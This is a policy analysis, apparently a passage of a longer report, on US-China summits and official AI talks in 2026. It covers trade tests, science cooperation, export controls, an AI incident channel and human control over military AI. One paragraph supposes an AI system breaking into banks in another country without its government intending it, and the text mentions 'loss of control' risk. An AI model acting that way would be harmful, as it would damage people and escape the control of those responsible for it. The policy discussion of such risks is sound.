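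ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credits the visit with advancing the trade and investment mechanisms and launching a dialogue on AI, but says it left the hardest questions unresolved. David Sacks, an Asia specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, was harsher in the Council's *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026). He calls the visit a possible "new low for substance" and names Zoo Atlanta, which is to receive two pandas, as the only clear winner.

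CSIS records that Reuters cited Kennedy on 23 September in a report that hopes of a new Boeing deal were fading. CNBC cited him on 27 September in an analysis headlined "'Tangible outcomes' needed for U.S.-China truce to hold". The headline's wording may not be Kennedy's, but it is consistent with the tests he set in May. On 28 September the South China Morning Post published a piece on his view of Chinese technology and the two Trump–Xi meetings still to come.

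The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged, and that Trump praised their "very special relationship". They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expected new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal to strain the truce. Three friendly meetings in just over six months had preserved the truce but had not settled the main disputes, as Kennedy's remarks about friendship would suggest.

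### The same view under another president

Kennedy sounds more critical of summits in 2026 than he did in 2022 and 2023. The obvious reason is that the two governments hardly talked for long periods under Biden, and Kennedy wanted them to start. Now that the leaders meet often under Trump, he asks what they are getting out of it. He hasn't said the meetings should stop, and he did not object when the host of the May discussion concluded that all three experts thought it good that such meetings happen.

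Kennedy's interest in whether promises are kept also predates both periods. In March 2020 he published a report arguing that the purchase figures in Trump's first trade deal with China did "not add up", and two months later he wrote about China's "poor purchasing performance" under it. That November, after Biden's election, he warned in a headline that a "plastic olive branch" from Beijing would be worse than nothing. He therefore did not lower his standards for what talks should deliver when he argued for direct communication in 2023.

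Kennedy's view has changed in one respect. In 2023 he treated stability as a goal, but in 2026 he treated it as a minimum and criticized Washington for settling for it. His opinion of Trump partly explains the change. In March 2025, more than a year before the Beijing summit, he had already written a paper on how America's "illiberal turn" would affect a deal with China. Readers can reject that argument, as Lin does, and still accept Kennedy's tests.

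These tests are better suited to trade than to the danger that worried him most in 2023, that either government would misjudge the other over Taiwan. Aircraft orders and rare earth shipments show whether China is keeping its economic promises, but they are very little help in judging whether that danger has eased.

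## Whether talks on technology and AI can reduce risk

Kennedy knows Chinese technology policy far better than the military balance over Taiwan. The newest channels between the US and Chinese governments, opened in 2026, also deal with technology. His proposals concern scientific research and export controls. He has said much less about AI, so most of the arguments for and against AI talks come from other people.

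### Joint research and export controls

CSIS's Track II dialogue on science and technology meets throughout the year. CSIS gives no topics or results in its public description, so outsiders can't judge whether the dialogue has influenced either government.

Kennedy's position on official scientific cooperation is clearer. CSIS lists a June 2025 commentary by Kennedy and Deborah Seligsohn, a political scientist who once handled science affairs at the American embassy in Beijing, titled "The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete". The agreement dates from 1979 and provides a framework for joint research. In 2023 ten Republican members of Congress, including Gallagher, urged the State Department to let it lapse, partly because American and Chinese agencies had once launched weather balloons together under it. It lapsed in August 2024, and the governments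 signed a five-year extension that December, nine months after Kennedy's volume on scholarly exchange called for renewal.

The extension is narrower than the old agreement. It covers only basic research, adds rules on data sharing and researchers' safety, and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which in American policy include AI. Defenders of the agreement often cite a 1990s study in which Chinese and American researchers followed almost 250,000 pregnancies and showed that folic acid pills prevent serious defects of the brain and spine. The study is good evidence that scientific cooperation between the two countries can save lives, but the extension does little to support similar work on AI safety.

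In April 2026 Kennedy and three CSIS colleagues, Kate Koren, Philip Luck and Ilaria Mazzocco, published a commentary titled "Reining in the Export Control Arms Race". The events of autumn 2025 explain the comparison to an arms race. In late September Washington extended its controls to companies at least half owned by firms already on its restricted lists. Ten days later Beijing announced sweeping new licensing rules for rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At Busan each government agreed to suspend its latest controls for a year. Talks slowed the race, but only after both governments had shown how much damage they could do, and most of the older controls stayed in place.

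Kennedy criticized the American part of this contest in a November 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "How America's War on Chinese Tech Backfired". His Huawei example shows that controls can hinder conversation as well as trade. American and Chinese experts who want to compare AI safety tests could face the same difficulty unless both governments tell them clearly what they may share.

### The first official talks on AI

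At their California summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, issued no joint statement and did not meet again while Biden was in office. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme dangers, while the Chinese had sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Singer co-directs a project on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Chinese officials said afterwards that they had protested against American restrictions, which fits Singer's explanation.

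In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi did reach one small agreement on AI, affirming that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone argues the opposite, so neither leader gave up much by agreeing, and the statement included no way to check that either country complied. Still, China accepted an American proposal for reducing risk, though it has often suspected such proposals of being disguised attempts to hold it back.

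Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, worked to keep the United States ahead in AI. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he argues that the two countries need diplomacy because their competition is intense. Sullivan is partly defending his own record, since the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips while seeking safety talks. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation treated the chip restrictions and AI safety as linked.

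### Talks resume in 2026

More than two years passed without official AI talks, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable given how fast the technology was developing. A contributor to Sinica Podcast's *ACF Voices on the Trump-Xi Beijing Summit* thinks Anthropic's preview of its Claude Mythos model raised interest at the White House and helped put AI on the agenda for May. Singer notes that Mythos was among the models that had found security flaws experts had missed for decades.

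In Beijing that month, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Bessent indicated that it might begin with how to keep the most advanced models away from dangerous non-state actors. This was an easy place to start, because both governments fear such groups and neither would have to limit its own use of AI.

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first on AI under Trump. On 20 September, four days before Xi's visit to the White House, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Chinese account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, ed., 2026),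 confirms that the trade negotiators discussed AI.

Beijing accepted within a week. After the summit, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both refer to the session due in November as the "next exchange", so the governments apparently counted the September talks as the first. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

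On 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to keep humans in charge. Ten days later, after the Shenzhen meeting, he announced a further agreement on military AI, but described it in two different ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". An air defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

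Either version would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, reports Xi saying only that AI must always remain under human control and does not mention military decisions. Until Beijing confirms the agreement or the governments publish a text, it is best to treat the agreement as Bessent's summary of a conversation.

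By early December, public reports had not made clear whether the November session had taken place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What Kennedy has said about AI

Kennedy has said little in public about how governments should manage AI. His clearest remarks are a few sentences in the CSIS discussion on 15 May 2026. He called one expected result of the Beijing summit an "AI safety protocol" and said it was "basically an extension" of a Biden-era agreement, though with a different structure. He did not suggest in that discussion how to test models or what the two countries should report to each other. According to CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), he and Mazzocco also discussed in a September video why AI safeguards might become a main focus at the White House.

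Kennedy didn't name the Biden-era agreement he had in mind, but he probably meant the commitment of November 2023, since in May the leaders had again agreed mainly to hold talks. If so, he was right about May, and "protocol" overstated what they had agreed. The AI incident channel announced four months later was new, as Biden and Xi had never announced one.

One of Kennedy's tests of Beijing's promises was whether China would "put any constraints" on its AI and cyber activity. He said the cyber activity seemed to have "gone off the charts". Two CSIS colleagues, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi, wrote five days later that the summit had shown how little progress the countries had made on AI, cyber operations and export controls.

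This test would be hard to apply to the AI arrangement. In their September statements, the governments promised to exchange views and set up a channel, but neither promised to hack less, so China could do everything it agreed to on AI and still fail the test. The test makes more sense as a check on Xi's broader claim to want a cooperative relationship, which is how Kennedy introduced it.

Restraint in cyberspace is also hard to measure and to credit to diplomacy. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. The American security firm FireEye found the next year that intrusions by Chinese groups had dropped sharply, but the drop had begun in 2014, the year before the agreement. American officials later accused China of breaking its word, and even with years of data, analysts could not say with confidence how much the agreement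 had achieved.

### Chips and safety in the same talks

Trade negotiators now lead the AI talks. After the May summit, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai thought this was because the trade teams already met often, and so offered a steadier channel than the diplomats who had gone to Geneva. The analysts also expected the talks to lean towards trade questions, including export controls.

This could revive the quarrel that spoiled the Geneva meeting. If the same officials handle chips and safety, each government may be tempted to trade one for the other. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such a deal would be risky because Washington could not take the chips back if China later dropped its safety measures.

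So far the negotiators have kept chip controls separate from AI risks. Stanciuc reports that chip controls were not part of the September talks in Manhattan, and the governments agreed on the incident channel within days. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xi still went ahead with the meeting and called for closer communication on AI risks.

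New controls therefore don't always stop leaders from talking. They may do more harm to lower-level talks, where officials need permission to share technical information and a government can show its anger by postponing a meeting. If the November AI session did not take place, the chip rule would be an obvious possible reason, though a scheduling problem could explain a short delay just as well.

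### What specialists want from the talks

Singer thinks official talks have a better chance in 2026 than they had in 2024 because Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, a leading research institute, has developed its own tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Both countries could now send people to the talks who do comparable work.

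Singer would keep the agenda narrow and start with how to test models. For example, the two sides could discuss how to organize "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix its flaws. Neither side would reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive information, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could help someone build a weapon. Singer also wants AI companies to advise the American delegation, because officials may not know which details would give away secrets.

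The agenda Bessent described in November, which emphasized assessing models before release, is close to this. But Shanghai AI Lab's work is better evidence about Chinese scientists than about the Chinese government, which chose to send diplomats to Geneva. Who attends the next sessions will be good evidence of whether the government's priorities have changed. Singer also convenes Track II dialogues on AI, so he has a professional interest in more of them, as Kennedy does.

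Those unofficial dialogues lasted longer than the official ones. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, so that dialogue began well before the Geneva meeting and continued while the governments were not discussing AI. Specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, also did groundwork. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall, who both once worked on technology in the American government, describe meeting people in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit to test ideas and look for common ground on "loss of control", the danger that humans could no longer direct or stop an AI system. They call such quiet work the foundation of serious dialogue but don't credit it with the leaders' decision in May.

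### Whether the incident channel would work

If an AI system built in one country broke into banks in the other without its own government intending it to, a quick and credible warning might persuade the victim's government that it was not under attack. Ruhl (2024) proposed a hotline for such cases in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, weeks after the Geneva talks. The two governments announced one more than two years later.

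They have not said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a government that sent a warning would have to admit that a company or agency in its own country had lost control of something dangerous. It might prefer to wait and hope nobody noticed. If it did send a warning, the other government would have to decide whether to believe it.

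A phone line that officials use only in emergencies is easy to ignore, as Austin found when Beijing refused his call about the balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking" before a crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, likewise recommend a standing dialogue, which they argue can last if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some practical value in attending.

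Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. It has survived almost three decades, but Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. Regular meetings can build familiarity between officials and settle procedures before anyone needs them, but they did not keep this channel open when tension was highest. The AI channel might do better in an accident unrelated to Taiwan, since both governments would want to contain the damage.

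### Objections to an AI agreement

Some sceptics accept talks but oppose what they might lead to. In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports crisis channels and discussion of military AI but warns against letting talks move towards enforceable limits. It argues that if Washington restricted its own companies, rivals could use the time to catch up. R Street cites two treaties that also began with talks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the great powers' battleships, but Japan abandoned it in the 1930s. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

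These are fair warnings about agreements that nobody can verify. They are weak objections to the arrangements of 2026, which don't restrict any company's research. They would apply to Singer's proposal only if shared testing methods became a condition for releasing models, and even then the disadvantage to the United States would depend on whether China enforced the same condition. R Street also puts a high value on the American lead, which gives some protection against Chinese models but none against an accident with an American one.

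Three days before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), writing in *AI Safety* for the Center for European Policy Analysis, predicted that the governments would agree on little. Their prediction was about right for limits on the technology but too pessimistic about the incident channel.

Talks may be worthwhile even without an agreement. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. This benefit doesn't depend on Beijing keeping a promise. But Chinese delegates can learn about American AI in the same way, and the more intelligence a meeting yields, the less openly experts on either side are likely to speak.
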